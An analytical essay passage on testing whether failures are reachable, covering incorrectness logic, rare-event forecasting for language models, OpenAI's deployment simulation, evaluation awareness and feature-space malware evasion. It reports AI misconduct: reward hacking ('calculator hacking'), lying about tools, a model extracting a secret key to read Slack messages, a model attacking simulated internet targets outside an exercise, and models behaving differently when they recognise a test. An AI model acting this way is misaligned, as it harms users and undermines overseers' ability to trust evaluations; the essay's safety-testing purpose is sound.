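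- **Hoare logic:** whenever *C* starts in a state that satisfies *P*, every state it can end in satisfies *Q*.
- **Incorrectness logic:** for every state that satisfies *Q*, there is a starting state satisfying *P* from which *C* can reach it.

Hoare logic can establish that a failing input is unreachable. Let *C* be the upstream code, *P* the condition that the system input belongs to *D*, and *Q* a condition on what the component receives. Proving {*P*} *C* {*Q*} shows that any failing input that violates *Q* is unreachable. For the mail assistant, *Q* might be that no message in the search results is longer than 2,000 characters, which an engineer can prove from the line of code that truncates messages. Six months of logs without a longer message would be much weaker evidence, because the logs would look the same if the limit were 40,000 and nobody had sent a long email.

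The proof works in only one direction because *Q* may include values that the upstream code never produces. Zilberstein and colleagues illustrate this with a program that requests memory and then writes to it. The computer may refuse the request, and the write then crashes. "The program ends normally or crashes" is a correct statement in Hoare logic, but it would also be correct if the program never crashed. Incorrectness logic can prove that the crash happens while ignoring every other outcome, so it can confirm bugs but can't rule them out. Outcome Logic, which Zilberstein and colleagues propose, can do both in one statement. For example, it can express that a shuffling function may return any ordering of a list and can't return anything else.

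If a language model is upstream, *Q* usually has to be very broad, because the model might output almost any text. In practice, the proof has to rely on ordinary code around the model, such as a length limit or a fixed list of permitted commands.

### Errors that need no lift

Some failures occur no matter what the upstream code does. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes Pulse-X, a tool that looks for memory errors in one function at a time without knowing what code calls it. Pulse-X finds many ways for functions to fail, so it needed a rule for which ones to report.

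Le and colleagues' simplest example is a function called deref, which writes the number 10 to whatever memory address its caller provides. It crashes on a null pointer, an address that points nowhere, but most programmers wouldn't blame deref, because callers are supposed to provide a real address. Le and colleagues call this error latent, meaning that it occurs only if the function's inputs satisfy some condition. An error is manifest if it can occur in every calling context, meaning that for every state in which the function might start, at least one run ends in the error.

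They prove that if a complete program can call a function that has a manifest error, then some run of the program reaches the error. A manifest error therefore needs no lift, only a check that the program can call the function. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the code, and Pulse-X reported some false positives where real code fell outside that model.

A latent error occurs only when the caller meets certain conditions. Le (2022), in a talk also titled *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, traces one through the encryption library OpenSSL. When a counter is zero, the function chopup_args allocates memory for a list and writes to it without checking that the allocation succeeded. The error is latent because only calls with the counter at zero take this path. But OpenSSL's main function sets the counter to zero before calling chopup_args, so the error is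 manifest in main. Following the condition up through the callers completes part of a lift without running the program.

Pulse-X found 306 issues in an old version of OpenSSL and reported 26. The developers later fixed 19, did not fix three, and removed the functions containing the other four. In a talk, Le counts all seven unfixed reports as false positives, which seems too strict for the four in deleted code. The paper's inspection of the unreported issues found many that were still unfixed and that there was no reason to fix.

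It would be a mistake to treat "latent" as another word for "false", though. Pulse-X also reports latent memory leaks, where a function loses track of memory it has reserved, because the caller is rarely to blame for these. Developers later fixed seven of the 14 latent leaks in the old version. (The totals imply that they fixed all 12 of the other reports.)

People can also misjudge reachability. When Le and colleagues reported a manifest error in another OpenSSL function, a maintainer called it a false positive because the function that allocates the memory stops the program if none is left. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the maintainer was thinking of the wrong one. The function involved in the error returned a null pointer when memory ran out. The maintainer then accepted the report and fixed the problem.

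Almost any failure of the mail assistant's planner would be latent, because it would depend on the user's request and the search results. The tester can't avoid the lift, and she also has to deal with a planner whose output may vary between runs.

### How many failed tries are enough

Chance also affects ordinary software when a program runs several threads at once. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives the example of two threads that share a list. Each adds an item and then removes one, so there should always be an item to remove. But if both threads read the empty list before either writes to it, a bug lets the second write erase the first, leaving one thread with nothing to remove. On an eight-core computer, this failure often takes more than a thousand runs to appear.

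Suppose a reachable failure recurs with probability *p* each time the tester runs the lifted input. If the runs are independent, the probability that she misses it *k* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the bug has a one-in-a-thousand chance *p* of causing a failure on each run, 300 clean runs in a row have a probability of about 74%, so they are very weak evidence that the bug is absent. Excluding a *p* of 1% or more with 95% confidence requires enough clean runs, *k*, that 0.99^*k* is no more than 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1, that takes 299 clean runs. Excluding a *p* of 0.1% or more takes 2,995. For small *p*, the number required is about 3/*p*.

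She may want to know instead how likely the failure is to be reachable after all those tries. This depends on what she believed beforehand. Let π be her initial probability that the lifted input can reproduce the failure, with probability *p* per run, and suppose that otherwise it never does. By Bayes' rule, her probability after *k* failed tries is

π(1 − *p*)^*k* / [π(1 − *p*)^*k* + 1 − π].

If π is 0.5 and *p* is 0.05, then 20 failed tries leave a probability of 0.358/1.358, or about 26%. That is a large chance to ignore if the failure would delete someone's mail. She would need 58 failed tries to get it below 5%.

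These calculations need independent runs, and twenty runs with the same random seed may amount to only one. The calculations also cover only the system input she tried. If the mapping was wrong, more runs of that input wouldn't show whether another email would reproduce the failure, and the 26% doesn't account for that possibility.

For the shared list, Moine and colleagues avoid repeated runs. They ask a language model that reports a bug to prove it in a form of incorrectness logic by giving an order of thread steps that leads to the error. A computer then checks the proof, which is valid however rarely that order occurs. Proving a bug they had planted cost less than a dollar on average, and the approach also confirmed two previously unknown bugs in a library called Saturn. They show that every bug in their model of the programming language has such a proof, but a language model's failure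 to find one doesn't show that the program is correct.

No comparable set of rules describes what a language model does with a prompt, so testers have to estimate *p* by sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. It then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This estimates *p* for one prompt, but a deployed system receives many different prompts.

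### From a clean sample to a billion requests

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They then used one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, to check all the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. They calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size.

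If a failure never occurs in 100,000 recorded runs, its rate could still be as high as 0.003%. In a system that handles a billion requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day.

Even this limit holds only if future inputs resemble the sample. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, and 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of eleven. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. More recent conversations should help, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) uses those from OpenAI's own products.

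Plain sampling is impractical for rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. By the 3/*p* approximation, ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure would take about three billion clean runs, yet a system handling a billion requests a day would fail this way about once a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from near misses. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have, for example, a 0.1% chance of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a modest number of prompts, see how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

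They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in their sample. In a deployment with *n* prompts, the top score should be around the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* gives

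ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

which they convert back into a probability.

To test this, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

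Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller test with full sampled answers also went fairly well. Its predictions of when some prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. None of the tests went beyond a thousand times the sample size, so a forecast for billions of prompts would rely on the line staying straight much further out.

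The method also assumes that the sample and the deployment draw on the same kinds of prompts in the same proportions. Even then, a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test where this usually happens. They told a model to keep a password secret and attacked it with a set of prompts, only 0.32% of which were of an especially effective kind. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one, so the forecast is too low.

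That test was designed to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. For all 11 models tested, it underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst scores follow the line, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password test. That may help a developer who can retrain the model, but a tester who can't should treat the original forecast as a rough estimate that may be much too low.

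### When an attacker chooses the input

A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs used to measure it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 queries. The method finds prompts that pass a mild threshold, then searches near those for prompts that pass a stricter one, and multiplies the probabilities, so three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and the estimates change substantially when the strings are generated differently. The paper therefore offers its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

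An attacker doesn't draw prompts from any such distribution. If one email in a hundred million would make the planner delete a user's mail, ordinary correspondents may never write it, but an attacker who has found it can send it to everyone. The risk then depends on how likely the email is to work each time and how many times the attacker sends it, not on how often it appears in the logs. With a 1% chance per attempt, 299 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues make the same point about their own results, where the total risk could be high even though no single prompt worked reliably. They studied only attackers who don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers, but real attackers may well adapt theirs.

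Jones and colleagues also warn that a search for the worst possible prompt can find failures too rare to come up in practice. This objection is reasonable if *D* is ordinary use, but if *D* is what an attacker could supply, the rarity of a failure doesn't protect the system, because the attacker can run the same search.

An attacker can keep trying after the tester's lift fails. They can change the wording, send several emails, or redesign the attack for the whole system. Researchers redesigned a stop-sign attack this way after it had worked poorly against driving systems end to end.

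## Replaying recorded conversations with a new language model

A developer who is about to replace one language model with another can test the new one on real requests, because users have already sent millions of them to the old one. Carroll, Williams and nine other researchers at OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
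2. Give each prefix to the new model, in a set-up that imitates the real product, and have it write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and have a language model count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

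This is carving as Elbaum and colleagues practised it. The prefix is the saved state, and the language model is the component that changes. But the old model's reply can't serve as the oracle, because two language models rarely write the same reply even when both behave well. The graders, instances of GPT-5 Thinking, therefore judge each new reply without comparing it to the old one.

Recorded inputs also guarantee less here than they do for ordinary code, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix. If the new model would have answered the opening question better, the user might never have typed the complaint that ends the prefix. An input that was reachable with the old model may therefore be unreachable with the new one. This matters less for estimating rates over many conversations than for judging a single failure, but it can still shift the averages.

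### Forecasts for three releases

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned.

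The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them in April 2026, after improving their software but before looking at any outcomes.

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Carroll's team compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations picked because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes in rate over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

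The gap is partly due to one category, extremism. None of the models produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so the prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, which counts as three misses. Without this category, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the Challenging Prompts score seven out of ten. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of the larger changes, but most of these categories have no comparable result from the Challenging Prompts at some or all releases.

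The forecast rates also follow the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A companion article, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

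On average, the simulation did slightly worse than the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, although the researchers had predicted it would do better. They scored each forecast by how probable it had made the actual count, and the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
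|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rates. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results almost cancel in the average score. The simulation would score slightly worse than the old rates even without calculator hacking, which widens the gap.

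The simulation did better than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is of limited use because developers learn which rates changed only after the release. A large forecast change isn't a reliable sign that the actual rate will change much, as fabricated facts and calculator hacking both show.

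The direction of a change is easier to forecast than the rate itself because researchers find the direction by comparing simulations of the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulated direction was correct, but the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was just over half the real one.

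### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaves as though it had looked something up. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Carroll's team found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed the behaviour before the release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT from the period they studied. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

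The same behaviour caused the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21. Sampling error can't explain this, because 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real rate.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. Let *r*(5.4→5.2) be the rate of some misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and *r*(5.4) its real rate. The forecast error is then a product of two factors:

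*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The factor *r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4) measures prefix shift, because only the source of the conversations differs between the two terms. The factor *r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4) measures environment fidelity, because the only difference is whether the replies come from the simulation or the real product. The two errors can cancel out, so the forecast looks perfect if, for example, prefix shift doubles the estimate and an unfaithful set-up halves it.

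With a perfect set-up, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the set-up must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that their fidelity errors came mainly from sampling software that differed from the software serving ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since dealt with. They don't trace the calculator error to a specific fault, but calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so it should be especially sensitive to how the simulation handles tools.

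It makes sense that the set-up causes the largest errors, because a missing or altered tool can suppress a behaviour in every conversation at once, while users' requests probably change only gradually between releases.

Prefix shift is smaller, and using newer conversations may reduce it. The typical category varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The researchers had sampled from long periods, and they now think using only the most recent traffic may have been better. But OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system prompts during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

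### Simulating the tools

The text of a chat is easy to record, but the state of the systems behind a model's tools is much harder to capture. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and earlier commands, and most of that state never appears in the conversation. Rebuilding all of it is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous because the test could leak data or delete files.

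Carroll's team had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They tried this with about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4. The simulator that writes the responses can use four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical response, including any temporary failure;
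- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need a network;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and asked it to pick the real one. With all four aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

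This shows that the responses look real, but they may still be wrong. If an agent tries to delete a shared folder, "deleted" and "permission denied" are both plausible responses. The real system would return only one of them, and which one it returns determines whether the failure is masked. OpenAI got stronger evidence by having GPT-5.4 redo its own recorded tasks, and found that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The researchers could use only tasks for which they had the full state of the code, so tasks that depended on harder-to-record systems may be missing.

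OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued 54,218 recorded Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The flags are useful for comparing the two models, but the tools that determined whether each action succeeded were simulated, so the counts don't show how often the live system would have allowed the harm.

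*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates the customers as well when it tests agents that help them with their bank cards. A language model plays the customer and responds to what the agent writes. When the agent calls a tool that depends on stored data or could change it, such as one that reissues a card, the simulator generates a result instead of running the bank's own systems.

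The simulation therefore stops at the tool boundary, and Alcobaça and colleagues list the backend's behaviour, delays, persistent state and side effects as untested. An agent that asks to reissue the wrong card would fail this test even if the bank's systems would have refused the request. The test would also miss cases where the bank's systems mishandle a correct request.

The comparison of simulated and real conversations covered four versions of one agent. The average failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, but this is weak evidence because, with only four points, unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about 26% of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers also wrote far too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

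Nubank uses the simulation only to choose candidates for a live trial, which seems sensible given these results. One candidate model failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. Engineers reduced these failures by changing the prompt. In the live trial that followed, the share of customers who completed their request without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points.

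### Conversations that nobody recorded

Even a perfect replay covers only the conversations that a developer has recorded and may use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Carroll's team used conversations only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they don't want to keep;
- chats by OpenAI's employees;
- ChatGPT Enterprise;
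- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models;
- Codex, which they studied only in the separate test of simulated tools;
- any conversation with a file attachment.

The forecasts therefore cover only part of *D*, even if *D* means ordinary use. If the hypothetical mail assistant ran on OpenAI's API, none of its traffic would be in the sample. People may also use Temporary Chats for more sensitive subjects, in which case the missing conversations would differ from the recorded ones in ways that matter for safety.

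Recorded conversations don't include users' reactions to the new model. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a user would follow bad advice, object to it or ask for more. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Simulating several turns might still help more when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, since people may then ask for different things.

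The method may also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. After GPT-5.4's release, Carroll's team audited about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurs at a rate of 0.003% or more. A simple count of zero cases would give a stricter limit, but the team assumed that the audit may miss any behaviour that occurs fewer than ten times in the sample. They also assumed that it catches every behaviour that occurs ten times or more, which they could check on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking.

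Researchers outside the company can't get even these recordings, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of older chats that Sheahan and Carroll used. Across three GPT-5-series models, Carroll's team found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

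Replaying WildChat conversations can also reveal behaviours that didn't exist when people wrote the chats. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at a rate similar to its rate in real use. A prefix doesn't need to contain the failure, or come from a model that had it, as long as it puts the new model in a situation where the failure can occur.

Sheahan and Carroll found a 37-fold gap between their errors on agent-related behaviours and their errors on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agent-related. The two averages probably give different weight to very large errors, so the 37-fold figure may mostly reflect a few very inaccurate forecasts. The comparison was also a fairly easy test, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where far fewer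 conversations involve agents than in Codex. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it replies). When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error about tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know how sure the model was.

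### Models that recognise a test

A real prefix also has the advantage of looking less like a test than an invented prompt does. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test misleading in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, and the test then misses a failure that will occur in use. Or it may behave carelessly because it thinks the environment isn't real. The test then raises a false alarm, because the failure depends on a cue that deployed inputs don't contain and is therefore unreachable.

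Carroll's team measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They collected its responses in real conversations, in simulations of those conversations, and in traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

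A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to alignment tests and 0.018% of responses in real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

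These counts miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI study what they call metagaming, a wider category of reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring. In one test, where a model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% over the later stages of training, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

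The close match for GPT-5.2 may also overstate how accurate deployment simulation is, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that another model began. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's continuations and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Rates of metagaming, a broader measure, were almost identical in real and simulated use.

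OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of evaluation awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because of evaluation awareness, though awareness that it did not express in writing could still have contributed.

Invented scenarios are more likely to be recognised as tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through six of them. Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1% of responses at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of these remarks and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

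The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite problem of how to interpret bad behaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for instance by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs.

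Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute is still investigating whether Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. If so, these results are much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then did things they were not allowed to do. An attack therefore can't be dismissed as a false alarm just because the model wrote in its chain of thought that nothing was real.

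## Artificial inputs with no known real counterpart

Some tests of learned components use inputs much further from real use than a replayed conversation, which is at least text that someone could have typed. The tester computes a list of numbers and feeds it directly into the component. The component fails, but the tester doesn't know whether any file, picture or message would ever produce those numbers.

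### From features back to programs

Malware detection researchers ran into this problem early. A malware classifier usually reads a feature vector that upstream code computes from an app. The vector might be a list of yes-or-no answers about which permissions the app requests and which web addresses it contains. An attack on the classifier alone flips answers until the verdict changes from malicious to harmless. To use the result, an attacker still has to build an app that has those features and does the same damage as the original.

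An app *s* has the feature vector *u* = *g*(*s*), where *g* is the code that extracts the features. The attack finds a change δ such that the classifier is wrong about *u* + δ. The attacker then needs an app *s*′ with *g*(*s*′) = *u* + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several apps can share one vector, and some vectors belong to no app. An attacker who works with images can calculate how each pixel affects the features, but feature extraction from software is a set of discrete checks, so there is no gradient to follow back. The attacker's task is the same as finding a reversible mapping for an ordinary program, but without the recorded text that Kampmann and Zeller could match.

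Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any real change to the app:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can alter. Adding code, for example, is safer than removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the app must still do what it did before.
- **Plausibility:** a person who inspects the app should find nothing odd.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

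Meeting these constraints also changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the real app has the vector *u* + δ + η.

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each "yes" and calls an app malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0. Two features that are common in harmless apps have weights of −0.6 each, so on paper, adding both brings the score to −0.2 and the app passes. But the code that produces each of these features also needs network access, which has a weight of 0.3. The app can only say "yes" to network access once, so the real score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the classifier still catches it. If a different app also scores 1.0 but already uses the network, the same additions have no side effect and the app gets through. (The numbers are invented, but the classifier in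 the experiment below works this way.)

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, a classifier for Android apps, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. They copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for the copied code never to run. Beforehand, they inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and they threw out pieces that made an app look more malicious overall. They attacked 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had caught, and 4,108 that a hardened version had caught. Every disguised app got past the classifier, excluding apps on which bugs in the copying tool made it crash.

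The hardened version forced the attacker to change more features, which had looked like a real improvement when researchers tested the classifier alone. But hardening made little difference to how unusual the finished apps looked, probably because one piece of code can carry many features at once. *PAD* (2023) also reports that side effects didn't notably weaken attacks in a refined version of DREBIN's feature space. The inverse problem remains, though, and *REPLICANT* (2026) still describes copying code from harmless apps as the most established way around it on Android.

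An artificial input can expose a real weakness even if no attacker could produce that exact input. In the Android experiment, the exact artificial vector that fooled the classifier may have belonged to no app, but the attacker could produce other vectors that also fooled it.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack with a real app can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists. A proof that no permitted change to the features fools the classifier therefore also rules out attacks with real apps, provided the permitted changes include everything a real app could cause. Finding an attack on the features is less conclusive, because it may not correspond to any real app.

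### Counting the states that prompts can produce

Testers can also make artificial inputs for part of a language model. The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Testers can treat the later layers as a component that takes hidden states as its input. The earlier layers are then upstream, and *g* maps prompts to hidden states.

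A short count shows how few hidden states are reachable. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and a prompt can have at most *K*, the number of prompts is

*V* + *V*² + … + *V*^*K*.

The number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Each prompt produces one state at its last token, so the reachable states are a finite set of points in a space that contains infinitely many. A finite set of points has no volume, so a random perturbation, however small, has zero probability of producing a state that is reachable in the strict sense.

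Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which limits the counting argument. A state made of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^32,768 values. Each token adds about 17 bits of choice, so prompts longer than about 1,930 tokens outnumber the possible states at a single position. For those prompts, counting alone can't show that a particular state is unreachable. The argument still works for the full sequence of states, because each extra token adds only about 17 bits of choice but 32,768 bits of state.

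In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) provide a way to recover the prompt from a genuine state, which counting can't do. They prove that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state at the last token. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one, and they show that ordinary training preserves this.

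The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the paper also tests for collisions in practice. It compares about five billion pairs of prompts in six models and finds none.

Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the observed state, then moves to the second position. This works because a state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the states at every position, not just the last one.

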